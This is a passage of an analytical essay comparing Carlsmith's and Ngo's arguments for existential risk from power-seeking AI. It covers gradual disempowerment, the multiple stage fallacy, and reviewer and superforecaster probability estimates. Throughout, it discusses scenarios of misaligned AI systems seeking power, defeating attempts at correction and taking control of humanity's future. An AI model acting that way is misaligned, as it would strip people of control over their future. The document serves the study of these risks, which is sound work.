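*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of the investigation that Ngo found missing. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because they can't function without people. Consumers and voters influence these systems deliberately, but the systems also have to provide for people because they depend on human work.

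AI could weaken both kinds of influence. Workers have received about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. If AIs did most of the work, less money would reach households by default, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Oil-funded states depend less on their citizens than tax-funded states do, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits might come to resemble the oil-funded ones. It would also have less to fear from its police and soldiers, because machines could replace those who might refuse an order.

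If people used one system to repair another, they could lose influence over the first. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would protect their living standards but give up political leverage, because they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people remain well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose that people direct $90 of every $100 spent today and AIs direct $10. If human spending grows by 3% a year and AI spending by 20%, then after 30 years

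human share = (90 × 1.03³⁰) / (90 × 1.03³⁰ + 10 × 1.20³⁰) ≈ 8%.

People are spending more than twice as much as before, although their share of total spending has fallen from 90% to 8%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

"Gradual Disempowerment" presents its account as an alternative to abrupt takeovers, but Carlsmith's argument also allows for a slow takeover. The important difference is that the paper's account doesn't need any AI to seek power, so solving the problem behind N3 and C3 would not be enough. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, argues in an interview with Robert Wiblin that even an AI perfectly aligned with its user wouldn't protect that person, because ordinary competition would still drive a race to the bottom.

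Carlsmith had already considered a related view in 2021, that of the researcher Andrew Critch, who wanted the field to focus on interactions among many people and many AIs rather than on aligning one AI with its designers' intentions. Carlsmith disagreed and said he would feel substantially better if people solved the narrower problem. Critch remained much more worried, and in a 2024 estimate quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, he gave an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction.

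Neither argument has a premise that could express Critch's worry. Someone who shares it might reject N3 and C3, assign a very low probability to both conclusions, and still expect people to lose control of their future. She has to add this risk separately. If R is her probability of a catastrophe from power-seeking, and h is her probability of a catastrophic handover if that doesn't happen, her total is

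R + (1 − R) × h.

With Carlsmith's 5% for R and a purely illustrative 10% for h, this comes to 14.5%.

### Whether people would let it happen

A slow loss of power gives people time to object. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson likes the paper's account of competition but asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. He contrasts this with AI takeovers and coups, where it may be too late to respond by the time people see the danger.

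The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) goes further in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who expect AI to take away their influence may start a major political conflict long before it does. Jedlička calls such a break in social life a "social singularity", and argues that the most serious disruptions may come from people's expectations of advanced AI as well as from the AI itself.

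This is a good reason to doubt any smooth path to disempowerment, but it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolt. They argue that companies and countries that hold back will lose out to those that don't, and that a state with advanced AI might be able to stop protests before they start. They and Jedlička disagree about how strong the resistance would be. His historical examples show that people can redirect a technology, but not that they usually succeed. The conflict he predicts could also give governments a reason to automate their armies faster.

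Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, notes that gradual disempowerment would remain a problem even in worlds that had survived the more dramatic threats, and he knows of no good solution. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a rule grows with the value of what it forbids.

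### Why disempowerment and catastrophe are separate premises

So far we have assumed that it would be terrible for humans to lose power. Carlsmith makes this a separate premise, C6, because a person could accept C1 to C5 and still expect a good future under AI rule. His definition of an existential catastrophe follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts any new kinds of moral agents we create as part of "humanity". A future full of flourishing AIs might therefore fulfil humanity's potential, even if no human had a say in it.

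Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith notes that this doesn't rule out a strong tendency in practice for highly intelligent systems to end up with similar, good goals, which would be a ground for optimism. But he thinks the idea that those goals are objectively right is a bad reason to expect such a tendency. If programmers build a machine that tries to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to try to win or to reduce poverty, even once it has learned what people mean by "good".

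Intelligent agents might instead converge on cooperation because it benefits them. Carlsmith finds this harder to evaluate, but he doesn't think we should rely on it. AIs much more powerful than humans may gain little by being nice to us, and intelligent humans have committed plenty of atrocities.

The future might also go well if the AIs' own lives had value, perhaps because they were conscious, felt pleasure or got what they wanted, or if their goals overlapped with ours. Carlsmith mentions these possibilities without examining them closely, but he takes the moral status of AIs seriously and thinks sharing power with them may turn out to be right. He wants people to choose this after they have had time to understand what is at stake, rather than have AIs force it on them.

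Carlsmith therefore gives C6 95%, which barely lowers his total. Setting C6 at 50% would reduce the total from about 5.1% to 2.7%. But C6 is conditional on the earlier premises, which assume that AIs did enormous damage and took power that nobody meant to give them, and this makes good intentions less likely.

That evidence is missing when people hand power over peacefully, so more optimism may be reasonable in that case. Davidson argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. In a comment on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett suggests that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He compares it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people regret.

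The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the people who gained power from the aristocrats were also human, and nobody doubted that their lives mattered. If AIs turn out not to be conscious, a peaceful handover could lead to what Bostrom calls a "Disneyland with no children", a rich and busy civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. Kulveit and colleagues think relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because people could no longer direct the economy's resources towards what they value.

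A gradual handover also doesn't fit Carlsmith's distinction between a future we choose and one that AIs impose on us. Companies and voters may take every step willingly without anyone choosing the result, so the handover might never be the informed choice that Carlsmith hopes for.

### How Ngo manages without C6

N4 ends with AIs in control of humanity's future but doesn't include the claim that this would be bad. That claim comes mostly from two other parts of Ngo's text. When he introduces the argument in *AGI safety from first principles*, he warns that humanity might "lose the ability to create a valuable and worthwhile future". Under N3, the AIs' goals conflict with ours and aim at outcomes we would consider undesirable. Anyone who accepts N3 and N4 therefore believes that the AIs in control of the future will be working towards something we don't want.

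Carlsmith's definition of misalignment, unlike Ngo's, depends on what the designers intended rather than on whether the outcome is good. If AIs built to run hospitals instead fought their way to control of the whole world, and then ended poverty and disease and governed wisely forever, C1 to C5 could all be true, but C6 would be false. Ngo's argument would fail earlier, at N3, because the AIs' goals would be desirable by our standards. A reader who added C6 to Ngo's argument, at 95% or whatever other probability she had given it in Carlsmith's, would therefore count much of the same doubt twice.

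N3 doesn't cover everything in C6, though, because C6 requires a drastic loss of value and N3 sets no minimum for how bad the outcome must be. AIs that wanted a future slightly worse than the one we would have made could satisfy N3.

N3 also judges outcomes by our standards, which might be wrong. Someone who thinks superintelligent AIs would discover moral truths we have missed could accept all four of Ngo's premises and still welcome the result. She could even agree that humanity would lose the ability to create a worthwhile future, because she expects the AIs to create one. In Carlsmith's argument, she would instead give C6 a low probability.

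## Reviewers and superforecasters: what regrouping the premises does to the probabilities

C6 has no counterpart among Ngo's premises, but we can roughly sort Carlsmith's other five probabilities under N1 to N4. This is the easiest way to get numbers for Ngo's argument, because Ngo gave only a ranking.

### Carlsmith's numbers under Ngo's premises

The table compares Carlsmith's April 2021 figures with the ranking in *AGI safety from first principles*. Each figure and rank is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

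| Ngo's premise | Nearest in Carlsmith | Carlsmith's probability | Carlsmith's order | Ngo's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1: superintelligent AIs | C1 | 65% | 2nd | 1st |
| N2: agents with large-scale goals | C2 | 80% | 1st | 4th |
| N3: misaligned goals | C3 | 40% | 3rd | 3rd |
| N4: control of humanity's future | C4 and C5 | 65% × 40% = 26% | 4th | 2nd |
| None | C6 | 95% | | |

The six probabilities in Carlsmith's argument multiply to about 5% however we group them. Regrouping can change an estimate only if it makes someone reconsider one of the groups.

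Ngo is most confident in N1, then N4, N3 and N2. If we set N1 aside, Carlsmith's probabilities put the premises in the opposite order. Part of this comes from the grouping, because the probability for N4 is the product of those for C4 and C5 and so is lower than either. Taken separately, C4 would tie with C1, and C5 with C3.

A ranking puts some limits on the probabilities. If Ngo gave all four premises together a 5% chance, he could give N2, the least likely of the four, at most about 47%. That is the value each premise would have if all four were equally likely. Carlsmith's 80% for C2 is far higher.

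### Why the orders differ

The 2070 deadline explains only the first row. If we set C1 to 100%, as the evidence from 2026 suggests we might, N1 comes first in both orders, but the other three premises are still in reverse order.

Ngo's higher capability threshold helps to explain the last row, but it should also make N1 harder to satisfy, and Ngo still ranks N1 first. His "concerted effort" clause also makes N4 more likely, but it should do the same for N3, since alignment research is part of any such effort. The clause therefore doesn't explain why Ngo puts N4 above N3.

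The requirement that goals be large-scale explains more. C2 is about what people will want to build, and someone could be nearly certain of it while doubting that the resulting AIs would have goals beyond their current task. Carlsmith raises that doubt later, giving C4 only 65% partly because the dangerous systems might have limited time horizons.

We can see what happens if the doubt moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that the AIs will have large-scale goals, and that C4 and C5 can't both come true without them. If we take this doubt out of the last group and put it under N2, the figures become

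N2: 0.80 × 0.60 = 48%, and N4: 0.26 / 0.60 ≈ 43%.

Regrouping the premises leaves the overall probability unchanged, but N2 no longer ranks first and N4 now ranks above N3. So Ngo and Carlsmith could agree on everything important and still rank their premises very differently.

The premises match too loosely to support much more than this. C2 is a particularly poor substitute for N2, so Carlsmith's 80% should not be cited as the probability that AIs will be agents with large-scale goals.

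### Three premises instead of six

Carlsmith did some regrouping of his own. His three-premise version drops C2 and combines the last three premises into one.

| Group | Three-premise version | What the six premises imply |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 65% | 65% |
| C2 and C3 | 35% (C3 alone, without assuming C2) | 0.80 × 0.40 = 32% |
| C4, C5 and C6 | 20% | 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 25% |
| Total | about 4.6% | about 5.1% |

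The 35% should be a little higher than the 32%, because it also covers worlds in which dangerous systems look attractive even though the incentives to build them are weak. For the same reason, the shorter version should have a slightly higher total, but its total is lower. To be consistent with the six premises, the last figure would have to be at least

0.32 × 0.247 / 0.35 ≈ 23%.

The difference between 20% and 23% is well within rounding for someone who gives his probabilities in steps of five points.

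If long chains of premises push estimates down, the shorter chain should give a higher total. It didn't here, but this is a weak test, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions.

### How far the total can move

When Carlsmith used low-end and high-end estimates for the six premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Moderate estimates can produce that range, since six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1%, and six at 86% each multiply to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

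He also had two general reasons to suspect that his estimate was too high, neither tied to a single premise. The whole story struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thought that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. Also, the people he talked to most about AI risk were mostly already worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his numbers, but only hazily.

### The multiple stage fallacy

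The best-known objection to Carlsmith's method is that it makes the estimate too low. Anyone can divide an event into many stages, give each a moderate probability, and multiply the probabilities to get a small number. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy.

Yudkowsky's example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages. Yudkowsky allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable at the start. But he thinks Silver was wrong to assume that if Trump passed the first four stages, he would still have at most a 50% chance at each of the remaining two, because a candidate who gets that far is probably stronger than anyone thought. In his original text, *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should use conditional probabilities find it hard to revise their estimates enough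 in response to something they are only imagining.

A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In a careless world, each of six stages has an 80% chance of coming true, and in a careful world, each has a 20% chance. Someone who doesn't know which world she lives in might give every stage 50%, which leads to

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

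The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 13%.

Once the first few stages have come true, the world is almost certainly careless, so she should give the later ones close to 80%.

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He argues that people who try to seem reasonably uncertain about each of n premises will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of premises.

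Carlsmith also restated his argument in positive form, as a list of ways things could turn out well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares points out that this can't correct the bias, because any one item on the list is enough for survival. He would rather see a list of conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. His example has three conditions: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

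### Carlsmith's replies

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith agrees that the bias is possible but argues that some claims depend on several separate things. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should split the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. An argument has to be divided skillfully, where it naturally divides. If one underlying factor drives several premises, he would make that factor a premise.

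He considers a few candidates for such a factor, including a very fast take-off and a generally incompetent civilisation. But he sees little reason why the difficulty of alignment should correlate with how soon AI arrives or how well society responds. The example above, with its careless and careful worlds, is therefore an extreme case, because a single factor governs every stage.

Carlsmith also has a good answer to the survival list. The list's result depends on humanity needing all three things, which is far from certain. For instance, people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem.

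He also warns, in a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that the opposite remedy, listing many separate routes to disaster, has its own bias. If someone lists ten mutually exclusive routes and overestimates the probability of each by two percentage points, her total will be 20 points too high.

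### Whether four premises are few enough

Ngo's four premises reduce the underestimate but don't remove it. By Soares's rule, moderate uncertainty about four premises gives a probability of about 6%. In the model with careless and careful worlds, the correct figure is about 21%, so the estimate is too low by a factor of about three, compared with about eight for six premises.

Fewer premises also make it easier to overlook what each one requires. N4 requires the release of the AIs, the failure of every attempt at correction, and a permanent loss of control. A reader who gives it 50% because it sounds about as likely as not may be overrating it, for the reason Carlsmith gives. I expect this to matter less for someone who has first worked through C4 and C5.

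Borrowing Carlsmith's numbers for Ngo's premises doesn't avoid the fallacy, because if the original six figures were too low, the regrouped ones are too.

### Two reviewers with higher estimates

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review Carlsmith's report and published a dozen of the reviews, including ones by Thorstad and Garfinkel. Soares, one of the most worried reviewers, put the chance of catastrophe at 77% using Carlsmith's three premises and at 69% using the six.

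His two totals are a better test of the fallacy than Carlsmith's, since he chose the numbers quickly and didn't try to make them agree. The longer chain gave a lower total, but only by eight points. Soares and Carlsmith differ by more than 70 points on the three-premise version, so most of their disagreement is about AI rather than how the premises are grouped.

Soares thinks C3 matters even if alignment isn't extraordinarily hard, as long as it is too hard to finish between when someone first builds a sufficiently capable AGI and when someone deploys one. Carlsmith expects years of useful work on systems already similar enough to the dangerous ones to learn from.

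Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about the step from C4 to C5. Soares thinks few AIs would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so he doubts that the world will get a warning on that scale. If it did, he would expect people to waste it, as he thinks they wasted the warning of Covid-19 by failing to ban risky research on viruses. Carlsmith had some sympathy for the first point and had been thinking of changing his figure for C5 to reflect it. He also found the Covid-19 example fairly compelling, but he expected an extreme worldwide backlash if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control.

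The forecaster Eli Lifland arrived at 30% in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He gives C1 and C6 the same probabilities as Carlsmith, so their estimates differ only because of the four premises in between.

Lifland mainly objects to how Carlsmith's premises frame the question. They encourage readers to imagine one system or group of systems and ask whether it will succeed, which makes it easy to forget how many developers could each make the same mistake. He thinks we should ask how likely humanity is to reach a "win condition", a term from strategy board games for a position from which players are confident of winning. Here, that means a position where nobody will deploy an AI that takes power. If safety requires stopping every developer from making that mistake indefinitely, very high probabilities for some premises may be justified, even though they feel overconfident.

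Carlsmith replied that the chance of reaching a really good future depends on too many other things, such as whether people misuse aligned AI. He accepted that it matters whether the world reaches a point where no one deploys such systems. Lifland answered that one can ask which situations would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe without asking which would be ideal. That seems right to me, and his question applies equally to N4.

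### The superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with a strong record of making accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $231,000 with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have a group of them review Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith published the results in October 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

Twenty-one superforecasters, some of them experts on AI, first read the report and made their forecasts separately. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters added theirs. After a last round of revisions in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

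| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Lifland | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 65% | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| C2 | 80% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| C3 | 40% | 90% | 75% | 58% |
| C4 | 65% | 95% | 90% | 25% |
| C5 | 40% | 95% | 80% | 5% |
| C6 | 95% | 100% | 95% | 40% |
| C4 and C5 together | 26% | 90% | 72% | about 1% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 69% | 30% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving them a joint probability of 42% to his 21%. They differed from him most on C5, which he thought eight times as likely as they did. The table's estimates for C4 and C5 together run from about 1% to 90%, so the forecasters in it disagree most about the claims that N4 covers. Nobody in the table gave a probability for N2's claim about large-scale goals, the one Ngo doubted most.

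The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability that all six premises would hold was 1%, five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their medians for the individual premises. This gap doesn't show that they made a mistake such as the multiple stage fallacy, which the survey included a question about, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. Suppose three people give two premises 90% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. Their own totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%, even though nobody has made a mistake.

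The superforecasters also answered questions outside the six premises. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happens, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Their estimate for Carlsmith's scenario was 1%, or a little over 1% if we assume C1. The risk is several times higher with a more demanding kind of AI and 130 more years, which is some evidence that the threshold and the date matter. But the AGI question was also broader, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

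### How much Carlsmith changed his mind

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much weight to give their numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on C6, since he thought it was largely a question of ethics.

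He did accept that he had to move a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he began at 10%, thought there was a 70% chance that the superforecasters would come in lower than him, and would have gone up to 12% if they hadn't. His average estimate after hearing from them has to equal the one he started with, so

0.70 × x + 0.30 × 12% = 10%, which gives x ≈ 9.1%.

The more strongly he expected them to be lower, the less he had to change when they were.

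Carlsmith also mentions the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and domain experts continued to disagree after discussing the evidence. A participant commented on his post that there had been barely any arguing, at least in their group. This makes the tournament weaker evidence that superforecasters stay calm about AI even after studying the case for concern, though it doesn't directly affect Good Judgment's study.

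### How such forecasts have fared

We can already check shorter-term forecasts about AI, though not those for 2070. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated that progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters on his panel predicted a lower score, but it had reached 94% by September. Experts could be badly wrong too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would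 solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

This record is a good reason to distrust superforecasters about the speed of AI progress, but that has little to do with why their estimate was so low. They gave C1 80% and C2 90%. If we raise both to 100% and keep their other medians, the product is

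0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.3%,

compared with 0.2% before. Their optimism is about what happens after people build the systems. On that kind of question, the recent record is kinder to them, since Todd notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP and employment by now.

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, made the opposite mistake in *AI 2027*, a scenario they helped write in which AI progresses very quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Its accuracy doesn't vindicate Lifland's 30%, though, because he gave C1 the same 65% probability as Carlsmith and differed from him on the later premises.

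Faster progress could still affect C5 indirectly, by leaving people less time to correct their mistakes. A superforecaster who expected slower progress in May 2023 might now want to raise her 5% for C5. If she doubled it and kept the other adjusted figures, her total would go from 0.3% to 0.6%. To reach Carlsmith's original total of 5%, she would also have to raise her probability for C4 or C6, or else raise C5 above 80%.
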